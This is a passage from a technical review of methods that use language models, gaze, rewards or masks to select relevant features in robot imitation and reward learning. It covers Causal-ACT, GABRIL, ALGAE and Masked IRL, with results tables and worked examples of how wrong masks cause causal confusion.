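*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a larger policy. ACT, the Action Chunking Transformer, predicts 100 steps of movement at once from a camera image and the robot's joint positions. The paper's modified version, Causal-ACT, multiplies the image features inside the network by a random mask during training. It then runs the policy 50 times with different masks and uses the rewards to choose a mask.

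The task is to pick up a red cube with one simulated arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay in the same places on the table in every training scene, and the researchers removed them for the test. The results table gives the share of test episodes that reached each stage.

| Policy | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| ACT, trained with six cubes in varied places and colours | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
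| ACT, trained with one to six cubes, also varied | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Causal-ACT, chosen mask | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Causal-ACT raised the rate of complete transfers from 0.23 to 0.82. (The paper's main text gives 0.88, which is the rate for touching the cube.) It did not need the extra demonstrations required to train policies on varied scenes, although the best of those policies did better.

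The score of 0.82 should be compared with the 0.23 scored by plain ACT, which also receives all the features. The score of 0.02 does not prove that seeing every feature is harmful, because the network was trained with masks. Training hid each of its 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 image features with probability one half, so a typical mask kept about 76,800, with a standard deviation of 196. A mask that keeps all 153,600 is unlike anything the network encountered in training, and Chen and colleagues mention this as a likely reason for the failure.

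A policy with a random mask reached 0.48, so random masking alone accounts for part of the gain. The search for a better mask added the rest, but it probably didn't find the true causes. Fifty runs can't determine 153,600 weights, so many different weightings would fit the rewards equally well. Trying 50 random masks and keeping the best one would have been a useful comparison.

The paper also doesn't state whether the extra cubes were on the table during the 50 runs. If they were, a mask that relies on them could still get a high reward, because they are where they were in training. If they weren't, the search had access to the test scene, which LGA doesn't need. De Haan and colleagues could search in the training environment because a policy that copies its last action fails there without any change to the scene.

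The cubes may not have caused causal confusion, because objects that never change can't help predict the next action. The policy may have used them as landmarks, or it may have reacted badly to a bare table. Plain ACT still touched the target in 87% of the tests and mostly failed afterwards, so it could still locate the target.

Chen and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need each feature to describe only one thing. They prove that the mapping from the true causes to the action is well defined even if the features influence one another. But if a single feature responds to both the target and a distractor, a mask must still keep both or drop both.

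*CausalWAM* (2026) also selects features without a language model. It counts a hidden variable as relevant at a given step if the action at that step depends on it, so it needs no task description and can change its selection during the task.

### Learning from where the expert looks

For GABRIL, Banayeeanzade and colleagues turn the expert's recorded gaze into a mask with soft bright spots where the person looked, including shortly before and after the current frame. They then add a term to the loss:

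$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GP}$$

The second term is the average squared difference between the gaze mask and a map of where the network's image features are most active. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The image stays intact, so the policy can still use something the expert didn't look at, but doing so raises the loss. The robot doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

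One GABRIL experiment directly tests the effect of showing the previous action, using 15 Atari games in two versions, one normal and one with that action displayed on the screen. GABRIL's average improvement over behaviour cloning was 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% in the modified ones. Gaze therefore helped more when there was a misleading cue to ignore. Combining GABRIL with another gaze-based method gave an improvement of 32.7%.

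However, GABRIL only partly solved the problem. In 11 of the 15 games, it scored lower with the previous action on the screen than plain behaviour cloning did without that cue. In *DemonAttack*, for example, cloning scored 734 in the normal game and 263 with the cue, while GABRIL scored 437 with the cue.

The cue was also convenient, because it was a symbol in a fixed place that players had no reason to look at. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL isn't designed for the copycat problem, in which the misleading information is spread over time. A pixel mask from a language model has the same limitation, because it could cover the symbol but not the motion between two frames.

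In CARLA, a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new ones. Collecting enough gaze data may take less work than it seems, because GABRIL still did reasonably well with gaze for only 20% of the data in the two Atari games used to test this.

These methods differ mainly in what someone has to supply besides the demonstrations.

| Method | What decides which features matter | What it needs besides demonstrations |
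|---|---|---|
| LGA | GPT-4's general knowledge | An instruction and a way to locate and name objects |
| De Haan and colleagues, trial runs | Reward | Tens of runs in simple tasks |
| De Haan and colleagues, expert queries | The expert's answers | An expert who is available during training |
| Causal-ACT | Reward | 50 runs |
| GABRIL | The expert's gaze | An eye tracker during the demonstrations |

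Asking a language model takes the least effort of these methods, and it's the only one available before the robot has moved or anyone has demonstrated anything. It's also the only one that uses no evidence about what the expert or the robot does. If the robot hit the pan in a trial run, it would earn a low reward, but LGA has no such check on GPT-4's list. It might be sensible to accept the language model's clear judgements and use trial runs for the doubtful features, such as the gripper.

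### How a mask can create confusion

Besides leaving a misleading feature in place, a mask can make a harmless feature misleading by wrongly excluding a different one.

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The expert's action is $a = x_1$. In the sweeping task, $x_1$ could be the position of the pan the arm has to avoid, and $x_2$ the position of a bowl that usually stands near it. A linear learner given both features assigns $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0, so it makes no errors despite the correlation.

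If the mask hides $x_1$, the learner has to predict the action from $x_2$ alone. The weight that minimises the squared error is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, a)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_2)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, x_1)}{1} = 0.8$$

The learner now steers by the bowl. Its average squared error on the training data is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, which may look acceptable. If the correlation in a new scene is $r$, the error becomes

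$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_1 - 0.8\,x_2)^2\right] = 1 - 1.6\,r + 0.64$$

When someone moves the bowl to an unrelated place, $r$ is 0 and the masked learner's error is 1.64. A policy that always outputs 0 would have an error of 1. The masked learner does better than that only if the correlation stays above 0.4. More demonstrations don't help, because they only bring the estimated weight closer to 0.8.

The causal literature describes the same problem in more general terms. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour cloning can fail when the learner's inputs differ from the expert's. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), a variable that only the expert sees acts as a hidden confounder, a common cause that makes other variables look important. The learner usually lacks such a variable because a sensor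 was missing or the recording was incomplete, but a hard mask deletes a variable that the robot did record.

Masking is most dangerous when it keeps an effect of the action and hides the action's cause. In the driving example, a mask that removed the pedestrian but kept the dashboard would leave the brake light as the best remaining cue for braking, and so would produce the causal confusion it was meant to prevent.

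When a mask hides the pan, the error on held-out recordings rises because the learner has lost a cause of the expert's actions. The error can also rise when a mask correctly hides a misleading feature that predicts those actions well, so a higher error isn't enough to tell whether the mask is wrong. In the GTA V experiment, the policy without the car's past positions scored worse on held-out recordings but drove better. To check a mask, someone has to let the robot act, or move the bowl and watch what happens.

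## Selecting features before learning a reward

Like a robot that copies actions, a robot that learns a reward can pick up the wrong features, but the resulting behaviour may be much stranger. The robot searches for the behaviour that scores highest under the learned reward. If that reward includes a small bonus for an irrelevant variable, the robot may accumulate a very large total bonus by doing something that nobody demonstrated.

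In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in three simulated tasks. Their learner receives pairs of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), with the better one in each pair labelled, and fits a reward function that gives the better one a higher total. The labels came from a known reward function, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with the true one. Each task had 52,326 labelled pairs, far more than a user could provide.

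| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. High-reward states in the training data had slightly faster joints on average, so the learned reward included a slight bonus for speed. The training data contained no very fast spinning, so the bonus hardly affected the ranking of the test pairs. But the spinning policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal the problem, and some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

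When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds, which are not part of the true reward, the reaching policy improved greatly. The more of these variables they left in, the worse it did. This is good evidence for selecting features before learning a reward, although the researchers already knew which variables to remove.

In the feeding task, removing irrelevant variables didn't help because the error involved a relevant one. The spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so the learner rewarded a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. A perfect relevance mask would have kept this variable, so it wouldn't have prevented the error.

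The researchers also tested the effect of removing a relevant feature. When the reward model couldn't observe the pieces of food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. The robot therefore needed this feature to learn the reward from preferences, though not to perform the task. A mask that suits behaviour cloning may therefore leave out a feature that reward learning needs.

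A language model may also keep a feature that is only an effect of the right behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) includes a benchmark in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples while the agent moves. Successful recordings end with calm water at the goal, so the learner may reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. A language model could easily keep the water as a feature because it sounds relevant to a robot carrying a glass of it.

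### The maximum-entropy model

Two language-guided methods, ALGAE and Masked IRL, learn rewards from demonstrations with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The model assumes that people usually choose good trajectories but not always the best one. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ grows exponentially with its reward:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\int e^{R_\theta(\bar\tau)}\, d\bar\tau}$$

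$R_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards at each state of the trajectory, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable parameters. The denominator integrates over every trajectory the person could have chosen. If one trajectory's reward is one point higher than another's, the person is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to choose it. Learning means finding the $\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a robot arm, so both methods estimate it from a sample of trajectories.

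ALGAE uses a linear reward, $R_\theta(\tau) = \theta^\top \phi(\tau)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ lists the total of each feature along the path. The gradient for one demonstration is then

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau \mid \theta) = \phi(\tau) - \mathbb{E}_{\bar\tau \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta)}\left[\phi(\bar\tau)\right]$$

The first term is what the person did, and the second is what the current reward predicts. If the demonstration stays farther from the laptop than predicted, the weight on distance to the laptop goes up. Learning stops when the predicted totals match the demonstrated ones. The method gets its name from using the most spread-out of all the distributions with matching totals. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these totals as an effective summary of the expert's behaviour.

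*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Abbeel and Ng's result that matching the expert's feature totals is enough to imitate the expert but does not identify a unique reward. For example, suppose an apple lies right next to the laptop in every training scene, so a path's distances to the two are practically equal. A reward with weights (1, 0) on laptop and apple then gives every path the same probability as one with weights (0, 1). The two rewards give different probabilities only after someone moves the apple. With just a few demonstrations, many features coincide like this by chance. Leaving the apple off the feature list removes the ambiguity.

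### ALGAE adds features one at a time

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ALGAE, a method that starts with a short feature list and uses a language model to add to it. Suppose a user guides a mug around a laptop, but the robot's reward so far contains only the distance to the goal. ALGAE fits the weight on that distance and computes the robot's best path, which runs straight over the laptop.

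GPT-4o then receives both paths as lists of coordinates, along with a description of the scene and the names of the features already in use. The prompt labels the demonstration correct and the robot's path incorrect, and GPT-4o has to propose one new feature that explains the difference. If it proposes "distance to the laptop", a second prompt has it write a function that computes this distance from the raw state. ALGAE adds the function to the list, learns all the weights again and finds the robot's new best path. If that path still differs too much from the demonstration, ALGAE repeats the process.

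Because GPT-4o writes code, it can define features that a mask over raw variables cannot express, such as a distance or the tilt of a mug. The itch-scratching task shows how useful such features can be. The reward model of Tien and colleagues had all the necessary raw measurements but never learned to recognise a scratch, even with more data and a larger network. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one variable indicating whether the robot had scratched.

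Unlike LGA, the loop also gives the language model some evidence about the user, but this means coincidences in the demonstrations can affect the selection. If the mug's path happened to avoid an apple as well as the laptop, the distance to either object would explain the difference, and GPT-4o would have to rely on common sense to choose the laptop. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's assumptions agree with what the user wants. The loop also has no step for removing a feature, so a wrong suggestion stays on the list and the learner has to give it a small weight.

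### Moved goals and moved objects

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE in three small grid worlds, where the agent had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or reach water, and on a simulated JACO arm carrying a mug. The arm's state consists of 97 numbers. The four hidden preferences for the arm task were to keep the mug away from the laptop, close to the table, upright and away from a person. In the test scenes, either the goal or the relevant object was in a new place.

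The Full-State baseline learns the reward directly from the raw state. LM-Feature prompts the language model for all the features at once, without a demonstration. LM-Reward also gets the weights from the language model. The score is the true reward of the robot's chosen path, scaled so that the worst path gets 0 and the best gets 1. The table averages the published scores over the three grid worlds and over the arm's four preferences.

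| Method | Grid, new goal | Grid, moved object | Arm, new goal | Arm, moved object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| LM-Feature | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LM-Reward | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Full-State | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Random path | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Full-State did no better than picking a path at random, so what it learned from the raw coordinates did not help once the scene changed. Just asking a language model for features helped a lot. The gap between LM-Feature and ALGAE shows how much a list that is too long hurts performance, since Peng and colleagues found that both prompting baselines tended to include many irrelevant features.

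On the arm, LM-Reward did slightly better than LM-Feature. GPT-4o's guesses at the weights seem to have been about as good as weights learned from a few demonstrations over a cluttered list of features. The averages are rough, because each score comes from five test scenes and three repetitions, and some of the arm's scores have standard errors above 0.15. Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE outperformed the comparisons on every feature, but in their results LM-Reward did about as well as ALGAE on staying away from the person (0.67 against 0.66 with new goals, and 0.53 each with moved objects).

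A bigger problem is ALGAE's stopping rule. After each round, the simulation compared the robot's path with the demonstration using the true features, which ALGAE was supposed to discover, and ended the loop if the two paths were close enough. This gave ALGAE a reliable signal that its list was complete and kept it from adding surplus features, while LM-Feature had no such signal for how many to include. Some of ALGAE's advantage probably comes from the stopping signal and not from comparing trajectories.

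Peng and colleagues list the stopping test as a limitation and suggest that a person should judge whether the robot is doing the right thing. That would be realistic, but people may accept a path that looks fine in one scene even though it reflects the wrong feature. Another option is to stop adding features when a new one no longer makes a held-out demonstration more probable. The trials on a real robot used only three demonstrations per task, which would leave little to hold out.

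In those trials, Spot performed three separate tasks. It walked to a watering can, raised the can to the right height above a plant pot, and carried a wet rag past a textbook without dripping on it. The researchers then moved the can, changed the height of the pot or moved the book. ALGAE scored higher than LM-Reward and random choice, by a wider margin than in simulation. LM-Reward had included the robot's position relative to every object in the room.

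Spot's results support the idea that surplus features do more harm in a cluttered scene. But each task had only three test scenes, and Peng and colleagues left out Full-State and LM-Feature. They also restricted the robot's test poses to safe zones, so a bad reward was less likely to produce bizarre behaviour.

### Masked IRL penalises irrelevant variables

Masked IRL starts with the whole state and trains the reward network to ignore most of it. Hwang and colleagues train one network for many preferences, with the instruction as an input. A fixed language encoder turns the instruction into numbers that rescale and shift the state before the network computes a reward. GPT-4o also uses each instruction to mark which of the 19 state variables matter.

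The obvious way to use this mask is to set every irrelevant variable to zero, which makes it a hard mask. Hwang and colleagues instead leave the state intact and add an *invariance penalty*, a training term that grows when the reward responds to irrelevant variables:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mask}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\ell,m}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(1-m^{(j)}\right)\left|\,r_\theta(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r_\theta(s\mid\ell)\,\right|$$

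Here $\tau$ is a demonstration, $\ell$ its instruction, $m$ the mask and $d$ the number of variables. The state $s^{(j)}$ is a copy of $s$ with a random number between 0 and 1 added to variable $j$. The difference between the rewards for $s$ and $s^{(j)}$ measures how much the reward depends on variable $j$. The factor $1-m^{(j)}$ is 1 for an irrelevant variable and 0 for a relevant one, so the penalty applies only to irrelevant variables. For "Stay away from the laptop", a mask that keeps the positions of the end effector and the laptop leaves 13 variables to penalise.

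Training then minimises the usual loss and the penalty together:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{IRL}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{mask}(\theta)$$

The first term measures how improbable the demonstrations are under the learned reward. The number $\lambda$ sets the mask's weight relative to the demonstrations.

The effect is easier to see with a linear reward $\theta^\top s$, where adding $\varepsilon$ to an irrelevant variable $j$ changes the reward by $\theta_j\varepsilon$. The average of $\varepsilon$ is one half, so each state contributes $|\theta_j|/2$ to the penalty on average. The penalty therefore pushes the weights of the irrelevant variables towards zero and doesn't affect the other weights. The network in Masked IRL isn't linear, but the penalty also discourages it from depending on irrelevant variables.

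### What happens when the mask is wrong

If GPT-4o mistakenly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, a hard mask removes it permanently. Under the penalty, the network will still use the position if doing so raises the probability of the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty.

The earlier example, in which the expert steers by a pan and a bowl's position has a correlation of 0.8 with the pan's, shows how large the difference can be. With the pan hidden, the squared error was 1.64 once the bowl stood in an unrelated place. Now keep both variables and add a penalty $\kappa|w_1|$ on the pan's weight. (The example uses squared error instead of the reward-learning loss to keep the algebra short.) For any $w_1$, the best weight for the bowl is $0.8(1-w_1)$, which leaves

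$$0.36\,(1-w_1)^2 + \kappa\,|w_1|$$

to minimise. The solution is $w_1 = 1-\kappa/0.72$ as long as $\kappa$ is below 0.72. With $\kappa = 0.18$, the learner gives the pan a weight of 0.75 and the bowl 0.2. When someone moves the bowl to an unrelated place, the squared error is $0.25^2 + 0.2^2 \approx 0.10$, about a sixteenth of the error under the hard mask.

If $\kappa$ is 0.72 or more, the pan's weight falls to zero, and the penalty does the same damage as deletion. The strength of the penalty therefore reflects how much the designer trusts the language model. Hwang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot, without explaining either choice. Results for several values of $\lambda$, with masks of different quality, would help a designer choose one.

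Under the penalty, a wrongly excluded feature can still enter the reward only if the demonstrations contain evidence that it matters. If the laptop stood in a harmless corner in every recording, its position would not help explain the demonstrations, and even a weak penalty would remove it from the reward.

### Results in simulation

The simulated task is to hand over a mug. Hwang and colleagues define preferences with five features: the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. A user can want more of each feature, want less of it or not care, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ preferences after excluding the user who cares about none of them. They trained the model on 40 preferences and tested it on 30 others. Before testing, they briefly trained it further on demonstrations of the test preferences, so the experiment measures how well the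 model adapts to a new preference when it gets some examples.

The main score is the share of trajectory pairs that the learned reward ranks in the same order as the true reward. Masked IRL matched or beat a baseline that received the same instructions but no mask, whether a preference involved one feature or all five. The baseline needed up to 4.7 times as much data to do equally well. Hard masks needed up to 33% more data than Masked IRL.

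Masked IRL and hard masking both beat the baseline when the masks were perfect. When GPT-4o produced the masks, Masked IRL still beat the baseline, but hard masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Masks that wrongly exclude relevant features would produce this pattern, because more demonstrations can't restore those features under a hard mask. Setting variables to zero can't be the whole explanation, because the perfect hard masks did that too.

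GPT-4o probably excluded some relevant variables in this comparison, since its hard masks should otherwise have done no harm. Its perfect recall on clear instructions probably gives too favourable a picture, because Hwang and colleagues measured it on only six simple preferences, each about staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The comparison of masks included instructions about as many as five features at once. Some of these concerned the mug's orientation, which depends on the right entry of a rotation matrix. The researchers don't report the accuracy of the masks in this comparison.

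### Instructions that leave something out

People often give instructions that leave out the object ("Stay away") or name only the object ("Table"). Hwang and colleagues generated both kinds of incomplete instruction for the six simple preferences and added a step to clarify them. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints, and infers what the user meant from how the demonstration departs from that path. If the arm swings around the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop". When two explanations fit, GPT-5 can return both.

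Its answers included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time, with an average of 1.12 candidates per request. GPT-4o then made masks from the clarified instructions.

| Instruction | Mask precision | Mask recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

With an ambiguous instruction, almost half of the variables that GPT-4o kept were irrelevant. Clarification removed many of these but slightly lowered recall, although the results are captioned as an improvement in every measure. The drop is about as large as the standard error, so it may be due to chance. A real drop would also be plausible, because GPT-4o keeps several objects when told only to "Stay away", but a wrong clarification makes it keep the wrong object and discard the right one.

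Recall understates the damage from such a mistake. Suppose the user meant the laptop, and the correct mask has three entries for the end effector and three for the laptop. If GPT-5 takes the user to mean the person, its mask keeps the entries for the end effector and the person. Its recall is still 0.5, although it removes all the information the robot needs about the laptop.

On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions scored 21.4% higher than the baseline with ambiguous instructions. The comparison favors Masked IRL, which trained with a mask and clearer instructions and also received clarified instructions in the test. GPT-5 produced five rounds of clarifications, and the researchers trained on the most accurate round, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers. Clarification also requires a demonstration, so if a user later says only "Stay away,"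 GPT-5 has no path to compare with the shortest one.

### Results on a real arm

Two experts guided a real Franka arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. This time the models received no further training on the test preferences. Hwang and colleagues measured *regret*, the difference in true reward between the best available trajectory and the one the learned reward ranked highest. Compared with the baseline, Masked IRL had 59.4% less regret with perfect masks and 44.8% less with GPT-4o's masks, or about three quarters of the improvement.

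This is better evidence than the simulated results, because the demonstrations came from people and the preferences were new to the model. But it doesn't test for the failure that made the reaching arm spin. The robot chose from a fixed set of recorded test trajectories, none of them absurd, so it couldn't have made an absurd movement even if the reward rated one highest. Using a planner that can generate any movement would be a harder test.

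The researchers also added noise to the irrelevant variables and found that Masked IRL's rewards changed less than those of the other methods. Training had penalised almost exactly this kind of change, so the result mainly confirms that the penalty worked.

### Changes that the penalty doesn't cover

The penalty measures the effect of changing one variable at a time from a recorded state, so a reward with no penalty can still depend on irrelevant variables in combination. For example, let $c$ be how far the table's height differs from its usual value and $d$ how far the person stands from their usual place. If both are zero in all the recordings, including the product $cd$ in the reward adds no penalty, because changing only one of them leaves the product at zero. In a home where the table is higher and the person stands elsewhere, the product changes the reward even though the user cares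 about neither variable.

The rotation of the end effector poses a similar problem. Nine variables describe it, but they aren't independent, and turning the gripper changes several at once. Adding noise to just one usually gives nine numbers that don't describe a possible rotation. The penalty therefore makes the reward insensitive to states that can't occur, and it doesn't directly test the combined changes that happen when the gripper turns. Replacing all the irrelevant variables with values from another recording would test more realistic changes. The noise test on the real arm is mildly reassuring because it appears to have changed all the irrelevant variables together.

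The penalty also doesn't apply to relevant variables, so the reward can still depend on them in the wrong way. If the user wants the robot to keep its distance from the laptop but every demonstration passes the laptop on the left, the reward may favour the left side, much as the feeding robot's reward favoured a smaller signed difference. ALGAE is somewhat protected against this mistake, because GPT-4o would probably write a function for the distance itself.

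No experiment compares ALGAE and Masked IRL directly. ALGAE's main risk is stopping before it has added a feature the user cares about, because a linear reward can't use a feature that isn't on its list. Masked IRL keeps every measured variable available, but it can't add a feature that its 19 numbers don't cover.

### Softer uses of the language model's judgement

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask users to give a reason when they choose between two trajectories. Suppose a user always prefers the robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one. Size and colour both explain this choice, so the learner may reward red. The reason "because it picks up the large box" shows that the user chose by size.

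ReCouPLe represents both a trajectory and the user's reason for preferring one trajectory over another as vectors. It splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it, and trains the reward so that the first part explains the user's choice. In the strict version, the second part must give both trajectories the same reward. In the lenient version, the second part may differ between them, but the first must account for more of the difference in reward. The researchers recommend the strict version when a few recurring reasons explain most choices and the lenient one when other considerations also matter. This choice resembles the one between a hard mask and a penalty, because a user who mentions size may also care about something they didn't mention.

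When the test scenes swapped the colours, ReCouPLe's rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of the baselines. Users have to give reasons for their choices, but the method then doesn't depend on a language model to guess what matters.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu give GPT-5.2 eight candidate features for a robot that carries coffee. Four matter, and the other four are the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. GPT-5.2 accepts or rejects each feature, and the system drops the rejected ones before it checks which of the rest the demonstrations left unclear. The filter is useful because variation between demonstrations doesn't show whether a feature matters. A feature can vary a lot because the user doesn't care about it, or because the user cares about it but neglected it while steering the arm. But if GPT-5.2 rejects a feature that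 the user cares about but neglected, the robot will never ask about it.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have a language model estimate how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. They use the estimate to set the strength $\lambda_l$ of a prior on the feature's weight $w_l$:

$$p(w_l) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_l w_l^2\right)$$

A larger $\lambda_l$ holds a feature's weight closer to zero. This resembles Masked IRL's penalty, except that the strength varies with the language model's confidence. If the language model wrongly marks a feature as irrelevant, the user's later choices between trajectories can still raise its weight. In simulation, this prior alone improved on standard preference learning. The improvement was larger when the method also discarded incorrect inferences from the demonstrations about the neglected features.

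One version of the system partly removes this tolerance. It directs users to focus on the uncertain features and treats their answers as depending only on those. The answers then provide no information about a feature that the language model marked as irrelevant, so its weight stays close to zero, much as it would under a hard mask. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the initial sorting of features carry over into the prior. Their study with twelve people used the correct sorting throughout, so it didn't test how well people's answers can correct the error when a language model marks a relevant feature as irrelevant.

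## When the model discards something the user takes for granted

People leave out of a request whatever they expect the listener to fill in. Someone who asks a friend to throw away a can doesn't add that it shouldn't drip on the laptop. A complete request would also be hard to make, because people often notice that they care about something only when it goes wrong. Similarly, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) write in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* that the preferences of people who teach robots may be hard to describe, and that listing them all may be infeasible.

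A language model that judges relevance from the instruction has the same gap. For "throw away the can", the can and the bin are clearly relevant. A laptop on the route becomes relevant only if someone considers what could go wrong, but LGA asks GPT-4 about the task. Peng and colleagues concede that unless the user mentions electronics, LGA has "no recourse" to find out that the laptop matters. LGA therefore hides the laptop from the policy, which learns the wrong behaviour. Their paper introduces PLGA, which infers unstated preferences from changes in the user's behaviour. Six of LGA's seven developers worked on the paper, so they are criticising their own method.

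"No recourse" is a little too strong. GPT-4's training data surely included the fact that liquids ruin laptops, but LGA's question didn't call for it. In some of PLGA's simulated tests, by contrast, the researchers assume that most people avoid hot objects, and they rely on GPT-4 to suggest that preference when it has to explain why a user took a different path.

An instruction that looks complete can be riskier than a vague one. When the instruction in Masked IRL was only "Stay away", GPT-4o kept several objects, which is sensible when an instruction is ambiguous. "Throw away the can" doesn't look ambiguous, so nothing in it prompts the model to keep anything extra.

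Better questions still don't help when users differ. In the PLGA paper, the probability of a reduced state $\hat{s}$ is a sum over the preferences $\theta$ that the user might have:

$$P(\hat{s} \mid s, \ell) = \sum_{\theta} P(\hat{s} \mid s, \ell, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid s, \ell)$$

LGA uses the single most probable $\hat{s}$ for the scene $s$ and the instruction $\ell$. Suppose 30% of users want the robot to stay away from electronics and the rest don't care. Even if the model estimates this figure exactly, LGA will hide the laptop, and the mask will be wrong for those 30%.

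### What people leave out

Some omissions are side constraints, which limit how the robot may do a task but aren't part of its goal. For example, the robot shouldn't carry liquid over a laptop, and it should sweep food around a hot stove instead of across it. Nearly everyone agrees on these constraints, so a model trained on human text can often supply them.

Personal preferences are harder. Peng and colleagues give the example "pick up my favorite object", where neither the words nor the scene show which object the user means. That user at least mentions having a favourite, but someone who always drinks from the blue mug may just ask for "my coffee in a mug". A selector would reasonably treat the mug's colour as irrelevant, and LGA's silhouettes would then remove it. The policy couldn't learn to choose the blue mug even if the user picked it up in every demonstration.

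Users also leave household or cultural conventions unstated. In one of PLGA's tests with Spot, the user wants cans to go into the recycling bin if there is one and into the trash otherwise. A kosher kitchen has separate dishes for meat and dairy. A language model can describe both practices but has no information about whether the user's household follows them.

In a footnote, Peng and colleagues warn that internet text, which makes up most of a language model's training data, is biased and doesn't represent people's preferences worldwide. If so, the errors will be concentrated in households whose habits rarely appear in the text, and an average over all users could hide them. Their studies couldn't have detected this pattern, because three of the researchers wrote LGA's reference lists and PLGA's user study had 12 participants, aged 18 to 29.

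ALGAE also relies on the language model's assumptions matching what the user wants, and Peng and colleagues admit that this "may not always be true in practice". If a user steers the robot around an heirloom tablecloth with a laptop on it, GPT-4o will probably name the laptop as the reason.

Some relevant facts aren't visible. A pan that was on the stove a minute ago looks like a cold pan. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen et al., 2025) describes a robot that has to take a plate from a closed cabinet and put an apple on it. The robot can see that the plate is dirty only after it opens the cabinet. A mask made before the robot moves can't take the dirt into account.

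Finally, the feature list may have no entry for a relation or a motion. To hand over a knife safely, the robot has to point the blade away from the person, but a list of objects includes only the knife and the person, not the direction of the blade. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that LGA assumes the relevant features are visible in individual scenes. It therefore can't represent a rule like "don't jerk a full glass", because a single image doesn't show speed. In these cases the language model may be able to identify what matters but be unable to express it in its answer.

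### A detour of the wrong length

A small example shows how a hidden side constraint affects the policy. A user teaches a robot to carry an open can across a table to a bin. In half of the demonstrations, a laptop is on the table and the user detours 20 cm to one side. Otherwise, the user goes straight.

If the language model marks the laptop as irrelevant and a hard mask hides it, the two scenes look the same to the policy. It has to choose one detour $c$ for both, and its average squared error is

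$$L(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - 20)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$$

The derivative is $2c - 20$, so the error is smallest at $c = 10$. The robot learns to take a 10 cm detour whether or not the laptop is there, although nobody demonstrated a 10 cm detour. If the laptop extends 15 cm to that side of the direct route, the user's path clears it by 5 cm, but the robot's path goes over it.

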